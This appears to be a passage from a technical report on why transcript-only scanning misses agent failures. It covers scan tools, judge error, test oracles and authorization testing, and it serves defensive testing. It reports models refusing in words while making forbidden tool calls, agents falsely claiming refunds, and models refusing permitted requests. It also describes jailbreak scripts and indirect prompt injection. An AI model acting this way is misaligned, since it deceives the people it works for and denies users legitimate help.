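# What Prompt-and-Response Scanning Misses in AI Applications and Agents

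## How an endpoint scan works and what it can see

An AI application is a software product built around a language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Examples include chat assistants on company websites and tools that search documents, write code or answer email. Firms test these products for safety and security before release, and much of that testing is automated. In an endpoint scan, a scanner sends a long series of hostile prompts to the product's endpoint (the network address where the chat window, or an API for other programs, accepts messages) and grades only the text of the replies. The record of prompts and replies is called the transcript.

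Red teaming means deliberately attacking one's own system. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists the most widely adopted tools for automating it on language models: Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval. Their attack catalogues differ, but *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes a structure common to PyRIT, garak and CyberSecEval. The scanner sends prompts to a target and records the responses, and an evaluator then gives a verdict on each response.

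### The scan loop

The loop is easiest to follow in garak, where every part has a name. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled the tool on Nmap, a program that sends packets across a network and analyses the replies to identify the machines and services on it. A garak run starts with a probe, a set of prompts written to bring out one kind of weakness. One probe asks for malware, and another uses the "do anything now" scripts, which tell the model to play a character without restrictions. Optional components called buffs vary the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing or re-encoding them.

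A generator then sends each prompt to the target and returns the answer. A single probe can send thousands of prompts. Derczynski and colleagues define a generator as any object that produces text from an input, so almost any product is easy to connect, but only text can come back through the connection.

Detectors score the answers. The simplest ones look for strings such as "successfully jailbroken", while others are classifiers trained to detect, for example, toxic language. One detector checks whether the software packages that a model recommends exist in the public Python index, because an attacker could register a name the model invented and wait for someone to install the package. Finally, garak logs every prompt, output and score, copies the apparent failures into a "hitlog" and produces a summary report. Some tools adapt during the scan. PyRIT can run attacks that build up over several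 turns, and garak has a module in which a second model plays the attacker. Even with these longer conversations, the record still consists of messages.

The headline number is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks counted as successful. Erez and colleagues write it as

ASR(E) = (1/N) · Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

where N is the number of attacks, xᵢ is the i-th prompt, M(xᵢ) is the target's reply, and E is the evaluator, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The general name for E is a test oracle: the rule or procedure that decides whether an observed run counts as a failure of the system. When a language model does the deciding, it is a judge. The formula has E on both sides, so the score belongs to the pairing of target and oracle, and a different oracle can produce a different score from the same replies. And E has two inputs, a prompt and a reply. There is no third slot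 for a database or a mailbox.

Erez and colleagues measured how much the choice of evaluator affects scan results. In the garak version they tested, 82% of the built-in evaluators were rule-based. They ran 25 attack categories against three models, collected about 23,000 prompt-and-response pairs, and had both garak's default evaluators and a general-purpose judge model grade the same pairs. The two sets of grades differed on more than 5% of the pairs in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six categories. Reported scores could vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator. Unlike these disagreement figures, the paper's accuracy figures (72% before the researchers' changes, 89% after) depend on correct-answer labels from a separate model, whose judgment was supported by a human-annotated sample.

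### What a scan finds well

An endpoint scan works well when the failure is the text itself. If a product writes slurs, threats or working malware, the reply is the harm, so the tester needs no other evidence. Disclosure of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, is nearly as easy to detect because the tester knows the wording and can search the replies for it. A scan can also catch direct jailbreaks, in which the user types something that gets the model to ignore its restrictions, because both the attack and the forbidden answer pass through the chat.

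Scans can also test many attacks with little effort. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) describes a garak run with 35 probe variants in seven categories and 210 combinations of model and probe, which counted any generation of the forbidden content as a successful attack. NVIDIA uses garak as a "highest-priority assessment of models before release", according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That paper gave garak no credit as open-ended outside red teaming, because garak catalogues known kinds of attack and such testing needs experts looking for unknown ones. This judgment seems right, but it isn't a criticism of using garak to scan for known attacks.

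Endpoint scans are probably most useful for comparing versions of a product. The prompts can stay fixed while the product changes, so a jump in the attack success rate suggests that something got worse. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the documentation for a commercial scanner built on PyRIT, recommends a scan whenever a team upgrades the model in its application. A developer writing for Microsoft scanned one document-answering app with three different models and got attack success rates of 0%, 2% and 12.5%. The model that scored 0% also had a hosted content filter in front of it, which caught many of the attacks. Because of the filter, the rates can't be used on their own to rank the models, but the developer can use them to see how changing the model and host would affect the app's replies.

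Endpoint scans are less suited to agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, considers PyRIT well suited to automating "the prompt-response side" of red teaming. Its *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* describes the tool as limited in tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long runs.

### Inside an AI application

Suppose an online shop puts a support agent on its website. An agent is a language model in a program that lets it call tools and act over several steps. The program around the model is the harness: it runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request by the model that the harness run a function, with a name and arguments, such as "refund" with an order number and an amount. (Testers also use "harness" for their own machinery, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the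 "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness".)

The client is a chat widget that runs in the customer's browser. It sends each message to the shop's application server, which checks who is logged in, adds the system prompt and the earlier conversation, and passes everything to the model. Document retrieval searches a store of help articles and adds the matching passages to the model's input. The agent has tools to look up orders in the order database, issue refunds and send email, and it also reads the shop's support mailbox. A memory holds notes about customers between conversations. Logs keep a record for the shop's engineers. Outside companies provide the payment and mail services and, in many shops, host the model.

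An agent's environment is everything it can read or change. A side effect of a run is a change to that environment or a message sent out of it. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainFuzzer* that side effects are common in deployed agents because people give agents tools to get real things done. They add that the model picks the tools and fills in the arguments while it runs, so similar requests can lead to different sequences of calls.

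Now a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The model asks for the order record, and the harness fetches it. The model reads the returns policy, calls the refund tool, then calls the email tool to send a confirmation. Last of all it writes in the chat that the refund is on its way. The ordered record of all this, with messages, tool calls, tool results and changes of state, is the trajectory. Ma, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ASEval*, a testing framework for agents, write a single turn as

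u [t a f]* r

where u is the user's message, t the model's reasoning, a a tool call, f the feedback from the environment, and r the final reply. The star means that the bracketed part can repeat any number of times. An endpoint scan records u and r. In the lamp case the money moved inside the brackets.

The word "transcript" can be confusing here because Anthropic uses it for the complete record of a run, including tool calls and intermediate results, which is far more than an endpoint scan's transcript contains. Anthropic's example test for a refund agent uses that fuller record. Its graders check the tool calls for an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation message, and then check the final state of the ticket and the refund.

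The result also depends on which endpoint the tester scans. If the tester scans the model provider's API, the prompts bypass the shop's server, help articles and tools, so the result describes only the model. If the tester scans the shop's own chat endpoint, the same prompts can reach all of these parts. The agent may search documents, open orders and even pay refunds during the scan, but the tester receives only the reply. A test report therefore needs to name the endpoint.

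The table lists the channels by which input reaches the shop's agent and consequences leave it.

| Part | What can come in | What can go out or change | In the scan's record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat endpoint | The customer's message | The reply text | Yes, both |
| Chat widget | Account and page details | Links and images that the browser displays or loads | No |
| Help-document store | Articles, including any that outsiders wrote or edited | Passages shown to a reader without the right to them | Only if repeated in the reply |
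| Mailbox and email tool | Mail from anyone who has the address | Messages to any recipient | No |
| Order database | Names, addresses and delivery notes that customers typed | Altered orders | No |
| Refund tool | The payment provider's answer | Money | No |
| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations | Notes that steer later ones | No |
| Logs | Text from every other part | Copies of personal data, opened later by staff or software | No |
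| Other outside services | Their responses | Requests that carry data with them | No |

A scan covers two of these channels, the customer's message going in and the reply coming out. Several of the others accept text from strangers, and that permits an indirect prompt injection: an attack in which someone places instructions in content the AI system will read, such as an email or a delivery note, while the user types nothing unusual. A scanner can paste the same words into the chat box, but they then arrive as a customer's message, and the test says little about how the agent treats its mail. (Scanner makers have begun to reach past the chat box; Microsoft (2025), for one, added checks for sensitive-data leakage and task adherence in agents.)

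Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, distinguishes agents from language models without memory. A model without memory takes one input and gives one output, so checks on input and output cover it. An agent keeps state between sessions, makes plans and uses tools with real privileges, and it can cause harm through a combination of steps even if it had permission to take each one.

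### The web scanners of 2010

Web security went through something similar. By 2010 companies could buy black-box web scanners, which work only through the interface an ordinary visitor has. They crawl a website, submit attack strings wherever the site accepts input, and check the returned pages for signs of vulnerabilities. The payment card industry's security standard required their use, so some people took scan results seriously without ever having looked at how they were produced. Two research groups tested the scanners in 2010.

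In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) built a working photo-selling site with sixteen deliberate flaws and ran eleven scanners against it. The scanners ranged in price from free to tens of thousands of dollars. In the set-up that gave the scanners the most help, out of three, a person first browsed to the vulnerable pages to direct the scanner to them.

All eleven scanners missed the same eight of the sixteen flaws in every set-up. They all found the textbook cases, where a hostile input shows its effect on the next page: reflected cross-site scripting (the site repeats an attacker's script to a visitor's browser) and reflected SQL injection (the input alters a database query). Ten also found a script stored in the public guestbook. None found a stored script that took effect only after the user previewed and confirmed a comment, or a stored SQL injection, where the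 site saves a hostile first name at registration and uses it in a query later. None detected that a customer could apply the same coupon repeatedly until the order cost nothing. A group of students with average security skills found fifteen of the sixteen flaws, missing only the unprotected links to photos that customers were supposed to buy.

The scanners missed some flaws because they couldn't reach them. None could upload a picture without help, for example, and the site's directory traversal flaw was behind the upload form. This problem applies less to AI products, because a scanner can test a chat box without crawling a site. The scanners missed other flaws because they didn't detect that an attack had succeeded, a problem that does apply to AI products. One scanner logged in to the administrator's area with the password "admin", and another posted a comment containing a working attack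 script, but neither reported it. Another planted flaw let a visitor run commands on the server without any output appearing on the page. Only one of the eleven scanners caught it, by making the server ping itself a hundred times and detecting the delay in the page's response.

The coupon flaw differs from the others in that every page in that purchase looked normal. To detect it, a scanner would have needed information about the shop's intended limit of one use per coupon.

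In *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing*, Bau, Bursztein and colleagues (2010) tested eight leading scanners on a purpose-built site and on old versions of popular web software. Many of the scanners missed stored forms of cross-site scripting and SQL injection, though they did relatively well on textbook attacks and server misconfiguration. According to the study's slides, *State of The Art*, some stored flaws on the test site were visible only to a different user from the one who had planted them. The slides also report that a chief technology officer acknowledged the weakness on stored flaws.

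Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2024) report in *Spider-Scents* that, to their knowledge, no black-box scanner automatically found the preview-and-confirm flaw until eleven years after Doupé and colleagues released their test site. They gave their own scanner access to the database, wrote attack scripts into the stored records, and looked for pages that displayed them unsafely. Across twelve applications, this method found 85 stored scripting flaws, compared with 32 for three black-box scanners combined. To confirm the flaws, a person had to check the 133 suspicious outputs that the tool reported. Of the 85 flaws, 26 gave an attacker no way to reach a user with greater rights or a different account.

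### Three levels of access

Olsson and colleagues observe that people use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box in two senses, to describe a method of testing or what the tester can access. The second sense is the one that matters for reading an AI test report. With black-box access, the tester has only the interface, which for the shop is the chat. Grey-box access adds some internal records or configuration, for example the list of tools, a log of tool calls or a view of the order database. White-box access gives the tester the full code, configuration and model internals.

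ChainFuzzer is an agent-testing tool that its makers call grey-box. Wu and colleagues gave it the agents' tool descriptions and, where it helped, the tools' source code. It compared each run's tool calls with the sequence they wanted to test. They confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of 20 popular open-source agent applications, and 302 of the flaws needed several tools in sequence. They did not run an endpoint scan on the same applications, so the results don't provide a miss rate for scans, but they do show that flaws of this kind are common in software people use.

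Readers still need to check the labels against what the testers did. Ma and colleagues describe their setting as black-box because hostile content enters only through channels open in normal use. However, their oracle reads the full trajectory, including tool calls and the environment's responses, which makes it a grey-box test when classified by access. A buyer who sees "black-box" on a report should ask what data the testers could see, in addition to which channels they could use to insert content.

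## Why a transcript cannot show whether an attack worked

Sending an input to a program is usually easy, but deciding whether the program handled it correctly can be much harder. Software testers call this the test oracle problem. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) discussed programs that people write to find answers they don't yet have, which leaves them nothing to check the output against. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and concluded that researchers had given oracles much less attention than other parts of test automation, such as generating inputs. Similarly, AI scanners can easily produce thousands of hostile prompts, but grading what happens next is hard.

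To test the online shop's support agent, a tester needs to know both what should have happened and what did happen. A tester who scans the shop's chat often knows what should have happened, for example that a customer whose lamp arrived intact should get no refund, but can't see whether the agent issued one. This differs from the problem with Weyuker's programs, where the tester didn't have the expected answer.

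According to Barr and colleagues, an oracle can use anything relevant to the test that the tester can detect, including the state of a database, the running time or the power consumed. In an endpoint scan, the oracle can use only the reply text.

### Two runs with one transcript

Each run ω has a transcript T(ω) and a value U(ω), which is 1 if the run was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. A judge that reads only transcripts computes some function E(T(ω)).

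Suppose that in two runs a customer asks for a refund that isn't due and the agent replies "I can't help with that." In run A the agent makes no tool call, but in run B it issues the refund before replying. The transcripts are identical, T(A) = T(B), so E(T(A)) = E(T(B)) for every possible E. But U(A) = 0 and U(B) = 1, so the judge is wrong about one of the runs. A larger judge model, a better grading prompt or a panel of human experts would also get one run wrong if given the same text.

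Suppose many runs share this transcript and a share p of them are unsafe. A judge that always answers "safe" is wrong on a share p, and one that always answers "unsafe" is wrong on 1 − p. Guessing doesn't help either. If the judge answers "unsafe" at random with probability q, its expected error is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

This is linear in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1, and the lowest possible error is min(p, 1 − p). For a whole scan, the lowest possible error is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all transcripts, weighted by how often each occurs.

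Suppose the shop's agent replies "I can't help with that" in 100 runs but issues a refund in eight of them. The most accurate transcript judge labels all 100 safe. It is right 92% of the time but misses all eight refunds. If a missed refund costs the shop twenty times as much as a false alarm, the judge should flag all 100 runs, and someone then has to investigate the 92 that issued no refund. The tester can't work out the refund rate from the transcripts, so someone has to check the refund records for at least a sample of runs.

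*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* says oracles can make two kinds of error, the miss and the false alarm, and so treats them as useful but fallible aids. More work could improve most oracles, but when a successful attack and a failed one produce identical transcripts, a judge that sees only those transcripts can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The argument applies only where the transcripts match. An agent that pays a refund will often mention it, and the transcript is then useful evidence. A tester can also ask a follow-up question about the order's status, and an accurate answer would distinguish run A from run B. However, this relies on the agent to report its own actions correctly.

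### Refusals that come with actions

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often models refuse in words but act anyway, by scoring both the text and the tool calls of the same runs. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with simulated tools in six regulated fields such as finance and law. Each model faced seven attack scenarios per field under three kinds of system prompt: a neutral one, one with added safety instructions, and one that encouraged tool use. Together with legitimate requests as controls, these tests produced 17,420 usable data points.

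A run counted as safe in text (T-safe) if the final reply contained a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools. It counted as safe in tool calls (TC-safe) if the model attempted no forbidden call. The study's main measure combines the two:

GAP(x) = T-safe(x) ∧ ¬TC-safe(x)

The model refused in its text response but made a forbidden call in the same run. Fixed rules classified both the refusal and the call, so no judge model affected the count.

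Even under the safety-reinforced prompt there were 219 such runs, with some from every model. That is about 5% of the roughly 4,500 attack runs in that condition, which may sound modest. For someone reading a scan report, the more useful number is the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call, since this plays the role of p. Under the safety-reinforced prompt it ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Under the tool-encouraging prompt it reached 79.3% for GPT-5.2, or 211 of 266 refusals. An oracle that records only whether the model refused, and treats refusals as safe, would be wrong on four out of five of those. Reversing the verdict would still leave it wrong on one in five. (A judge that read the full wording might do somewhat better, because the refusals weren't word-for-word identical.)

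The score counts attempts, so the 219 cases shouldn't be read as completed harms. The tools were mock-ups that returned their data to any caller. A third of the planned runs had an enforcement layer that blocked forbidden calls, so some of the refusals may be accurate reports of a block. In other runs the model may have fetched the data and then withheld it, because the scored reply comes after the tool calls. Withholding the result makes some difference for a record lookup but none for a refund, because the money has already gone. The rules also flagged 3.8% of the legitimate control runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's, so the DeepSeek figure needs the most caution.

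*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a refusal in plain chat predicts what the same model does once it has tools. The study used 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three: a chat request without tools, an ordinary request with tools, and a request with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. Twenty fixed rules checked the tool calls and their arguments. Models made an unsafe call in the ordinary tool version of 10% (Command R 7B) to 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. With added pressure, the highest rate was 66%.

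The chat refusal rate did not predict these results well. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat, 75% and 76%, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls after 52% of its refusals and Llama after 23%. Command R's low figure is also less reassuring because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues took the refusal from one run and the tool call from another, so their results apply to scanning a model provider's API without tools and then relying on that scan for a product that has them. Cartagena and Teixeira took both from the same run, which is closer to scanning the product's own chat. The newer study is limited to five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, generally smaller than the frontier models in the earlier study, and it recorded tool calls without executing them.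 Its tool prompts named the tools but its chat prompts didn't, so the wording changed along with the availability of tools.

The appendix to *Behavior Beyond Text* includes examples from single runs. In one, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to pull a patient's record quietly, without an access request. The model declined in its reply and requested the patient's ID, but the log shows that in the same turn it called the record tool with an ID the user had never given and requested protected health information.

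*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with a tool that fetches web pages. On harmful requests, 33.6% of tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. This figure can't be compared directly with the share of refusals that came with a call. The tool was also read-only, so a call did little damage in itself. Monitoring only tool calls can miss harmful answers, too. Mistral-7B called the tool on 7.8% of harmful requests, but gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge in 64.5% of the remaining runs.

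The cause of the divergence isn't settled. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mostly shapes text and carries over only partly to tool calls. Gupta and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in their five models. Weaker activity predicted unsafe calls fairly well, with scores of 0.76 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But restoring the activity to its chat level reversed only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool at all. In the fifth, Gemma, it reversed 90%, again almost entirely by suppressing calls. So a weakened refusal signal is probably only part of the explanation.

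### Claims of things that never happened

A reply can also describe a success that never happened. The shop's agent may write that a refund is on its way without calling the refund tool. Customer-service agents sometimes claim actions they never performed, and Cartagena and Teixeira report preliminary observations of models announcing success on tasks that the enforcement layer had blocked. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that announces a booking, when the actual outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Salesforce recommends checking the billing system to confirm that a refund was made and that nothing else changed that shouldn't have.

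A transcript can also appear to show a leak that didn't happen. If a tester asks for another customer's address, the model may invent a plausible one, and a judge that sees a name and a street will probably record a leak. A real address and an invented one can look the same to anyone without access to the customer records.

Misses and false alarms can also cancel out in the total. A scan that misses eight real refunds and counts eight that never happened reports the correct number of successful attacks but is wrong about all sixteen runs. An engineer working from its results would then try to fix the wrong cases.

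### What judge errors do to the attack success rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when attack success rates can support claims that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. According to the paper, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing and measure them accurately.

Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. For one attempt per prompt, the expected attack success rate is

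E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their worked example, attacks succeed half the time on both of two systems (α = 0.5), and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected scores are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. A reader would conclude that the second system was less safe, although only the judge's mistakes differed.

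When safe and unsafe runs share a transcript, the judge treats them alike, so TPR equals FPR and α drops out of the formula. The expected score for those runs would be the same whether the agent had refunded nobody or everybody.

Chouldechova and colleagues define even their ideal success criterion as a function of the prompt and the response. That definition suits jailbreaking, their running example, but not attacks on a refund agent.

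Their other condition is often not met in published comparisons. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but they picked the best of 392 responses to each prompt for their own method and used a single response for the rival. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues got an 83% success rate on Llama 2 7B just by taking 160 prompts from another jailbreak study and sending each one 50 times, unmodified, with the model's randomness turned up. Some of those supposedly harmful prompts were harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

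They recommend defining success precisely before the test and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. This is good advice for agents too, but the correct labels for a sample of agent runs have to come from the environment, because people labeling from transcripts would miss the same things as the judge.

### What each kind of oracle needs to observe

Testers have several ways to decide whether a run failed, and each needs different evidence. The table applies five of them to the shop.

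| Oracle | Example for the shop | What it must observe | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified rule | No refund without an approved return | Tool calls with their arguments, or the refund and return records | Someone has to write the rule and keep it current |
| Comparison of two versions | The old and new releases pay the same refunds on the same cases | Refund records from both versions | Both versions may share a flaw |
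| Metamorphic relation | A change of greeting leaves the refund amount unchanged | Refund amounts from both runs | Amounts that are wrong in the same way pass |
| Canary | A unique fake address planted in another customer's record | Every place where the address could wrongly appear | A leak through an unwatched route goes unnoticed |
| Judge | A model grades whether the agent followed the returns policy | Whatever evidence the policy question depends on | Errors that vary between systems |

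A specified rule is the most direct choice when the shop has clear policies. The rule has to check a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, because otherwise it would flag legitimate refunds too. A rule meant to detect completed refunds also has to check the payment record, since a tool call shows only that the agent attempted a refund.

Comparing two versions of a program, also called differential testing, helps when nobody has written down the right answer. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to the pseudo-oracle, a second program that a different team writes independently and whose output should match the first program's. Regression testing compares a new release with the previous one in the same way. If the previous release already paid refunds it shouldn't have, a new release that pays the same refunds will still pass the comparison.

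A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the results of two or more runs of the same system should relate. Barr and colleagues illustrate it with the exponential function. A tester may not know the value of e^0.3, but multiplying the program's answers for 0.3 and −0.3 should give 1. In the shop, a tester may not know the correct refund for a complicated order, but a different greeting shouldn't change it. A language model's output varies between runs, so a single difference proves little, and the tester needs to compare repeated runs statistically. The tester must also compare the refunds themselves, because comparing only the replies would miss a case where both runs gave the same refusal but one issued a refund anyway.

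Canaries work differently because the tester plants the evidence in advance. The planted personal data in *Mind the GAP* served as canaries, since a model is very unlikely to invent the exact values. If a canary appears in a reply, an endpoint scan can prove a leak from the reply alone. If it doesn't appear, the agent may still have put the value in an email or a web request.

A judge is the most flexible of the five and can handle policies that are hard to turn into code, but its verdict may change when only the wording of a run changes. It can read tool calls and database records as well as chat, so a team that already uses a judge on transcripts can keep it and add the refund record to its input. That record is enough for the judge to tell run A from run B.

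## Actions and data beyond the user's permissions

A refund record shows a tester that the shop paid someone. To judge whether it should have, the tester also needs to know who asked and what that person may do. Deciding what a user may do is called authorization, and software has to get it right at two levels. Function-level authorization covers operations, such as letting a support clerk but not a customer list all of today's orders. Object-level authorization covers individual records. For example, a customer named Maria may look up her own order, 1001, but not Tom's order, 1002.

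An insecure direct object reference is a common object-level failure in which a program takes a record number from a request and returns the record without checking whose it is. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found this flaw in McHire, a website where many McDonald's restaurants screen job applicants with a chatbot called Olivia. They got into the site's back end with "123456" as both username and password. According to ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald's Job Applications at Risk Due to Default Password*, they also submitted a test application to a sample franchise, changed the application ID slightly, and could then read other applicants' data. About 64 million records were within reach, though McDonald's said the researchers viewed only five, Communications of the ACM reported. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Paradox.ai, which runs the chatbot, acknowledged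 the findings.

The flaw was in the API behind the chat, so the researchers didn't need to trick Olivia. An endpoint scan could have sent Olivia thousands of hostile prompts without reaching the flaw.

### How an agent fetches someone else's order

With an agent, a user can ask for a record instead of editing record numbers. Suppose the shop gives its support agent one service account (a login for a program rather than a person) that can read every order.

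1. Maria logs in, and the shop's server confirms who she is.
2. She asks where order 1002 is.
3. The model requests the order-lookup tool with the number 1002.
4. The harness passes the request to the order database, using the service account.
5. The database checks the service account's rights, which cover all orders, and returns Tom's record.
6. The model replies that the parcel will reach 14 Mill Lane on Thursday.

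The reply is correct and polite, so a judge that reads only the chat would probably grade it as good service. A scan that uses one account rarely gets such a reply, because the tester has only that account's orders to ask about. Even if the scanner guesses a valid order number, the address in the reply could be made up.

This is a confused deputy: a program with wide rights acts for someone with narrow ones and uses its own rights to do it. The term goes back to a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it with a set R of permitted pairs of subject and resource. The agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

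(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In the shop, (Maria, order 1002) is not in R, and (agent, order 1002) is.

The same thing can happen further down a chain of agents. In a worked example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user lets one agent summarize the invoices in an inbox. That agent hands a task to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the finance agent makes a payment with a valid credential. The payment service can check the credential but can't tell that the user never allowed any payments. (The example begins with an instruction planted in an email, but a vague request from an honest user could go wrong in the same way.)

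Agent frameworks don't prevent actions beyond the user's permissions by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent has and deciding whether a particular call, with its specific values, is allowed for this user. Its audit of the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit found that all three limit the available tools, but none by default checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. LangChain, for example, finds the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. An attacker's account number would pass that check if it had the right form. In a demonstration on a mock payment system, LangChain's default path changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, while an added policy check blocked the identical call.

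Developers can add such a check inside the tool or in front of it, so the audit doesn't show how many products have the flaw. For the shop, the permitted orders differ by customer, so the check depends on the customer's identity. The harness has to take that identity from the login session, because the check is useless if the model supplies it as an argument.

### Can the model decide for itself?

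Some developers may hope a capable model will notice that Maria is asking about somebody else's order. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on this kind of judgment, using 135 pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in a pair have the same request and target but differ in one field, such as the list of things the user may do. The agent should act in one scenario and refuse in the other, and it passes only if it gets both right. The harness recorded the tool calls without executing them.

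Without information about permissions, the two halves of each pair looked identical to the models. They carried out both halves of 55% of pairs and passed 5.8% of pairs, which is just random variation. The pass rate rose to 49% when the harness supplied the user's permissions and labelled the source of each document. On the confused-deputy pairs, a list of permissions alone raised the pass rate from 4.9% to 51.8%.

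Siu and colleagues also calculated that if software blocked every forbidden call, the pass rate would reach only 63%, because the models still failed to carry out more than a third of the requests they should have accepted. They often objected that the data was sensitive, even though the user had permission to see it. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a lookup in a permissions table takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, so there seems to be little reason to leave this decision to a model.

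The paired design also matters for ordinary testing, because an agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of forbidden ones. With full information, the models refused 86% of the forbidden requests, so they would have scored 86% on such a test, compared with 49% on the paired test. Four of the models, including GPT-5.4, refused 98% to 100% of forbidden requests but completed only 33% to 61% of permitted ones.

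Siu and colleagues also audited OpenClaw and three related open-source programs for running agents. None of the four gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of the user's permissions, and the audit found no check that compares a tool call with those permissions. OpenClaw's security policy describes it as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, and leaving these out is defensible for that use. A company that offered it to many customers would have to build the missing check.

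### Two accounts and a matrix

The remedy is to test with at least two accounts in the same role, plus one for each other role. The tester gives each customer account its own records and writes down what should happen for every combination of role, object and tool. Here is a small matrix for the shop. Both orders have approved returns, so a refund should be denied only when the user lacks permission.

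| Request | Maria (customer, owns 1001) | Tom (customer, owns 1002) | Support clerk | Visitor, not logged in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 1001 | Allow | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Look up order 1002 | Deny | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Refund order 1001 | Allow | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Refund order 1002 | Deny | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| List all of today's orders | Deny | Deny | Allow | Deny |

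The matrix has 20 cells, and excess permissions can show up only in the 11 marked "Deny". A scan that logs in as Maria and has information only about her order can test one of those 11, the request for all of today's orders.

Before the run, the tester puts a canary in each order, such as a delivery note with a unique code. If Tom's code then appears in a reply to Maria, that proves a leak. For refunds, the tester checks the payment records.

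The tester then compares each "Deny" cell with an "Allow" cell for the same request. If Tom can't look up order 1002 either, the lookup tool may be broken, so Maria's failure doesn't show that the permission check works.

When the model decides whether to make the forbidden call, the test needs to be repeated many times. If the model makes the call in one run out of twenty, twenty attempts will all come out clean about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A tester with grey-box access can do better by bypassing the model and sending the forbidden tool call straight to the harness in Maria's session. If that call succeeds, only the model's refusals were protecting Tom's order.

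Real matrices get large, but the tester doesn't need a row for every order. One record for each relationship is usually enough: the user's own, another customer's, and another company's. Some extra rows are worth adding. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which covers agents that query business records, separates access to a person or thing, to a business area, and to individual fields. For example, the clerk may need Tom's address but not his payment details. The paper also notes that permissions have to narrow the list of candidates before the agent asks the user to choose between them, or the question itself can leak data, which is easy to overlook. If Maria asks about "the Smith order" and the agent asks whether she means Tom Smith in Leeds or Ann Smith in York, it has already told her about two other customers.

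ServiceNow, whose software runs helpdesks and other workflows for large companies, had a serious flaw that could let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and act with that user's rights. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official vulnerability record, lists ServiceNow's Now Assist AI Agents and Virtual Agent API as affected. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni reported the flaw in October 2025, and The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A scanner that only tests while logged in can't detect this kind of flaw.

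A matrix for a product that serves several companies also needs accounts in at least two of them. In May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, released a server that let AI applications read its customers' data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. A bug in the server could expose one company's data to users at other companies. According to UpGuard's timeline, the bug appears to have been present from the release on 1 May until Asana discovered it on 4 June. Nudge Security gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists tasks, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error, as Lyons noted in The Register, so outsiders can't be sure which test would have triggered it. The obvious test is to set up two test companies, plant a canary task in each, and search for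 each task from the other company's account.

### How permissions get lost in retrieval

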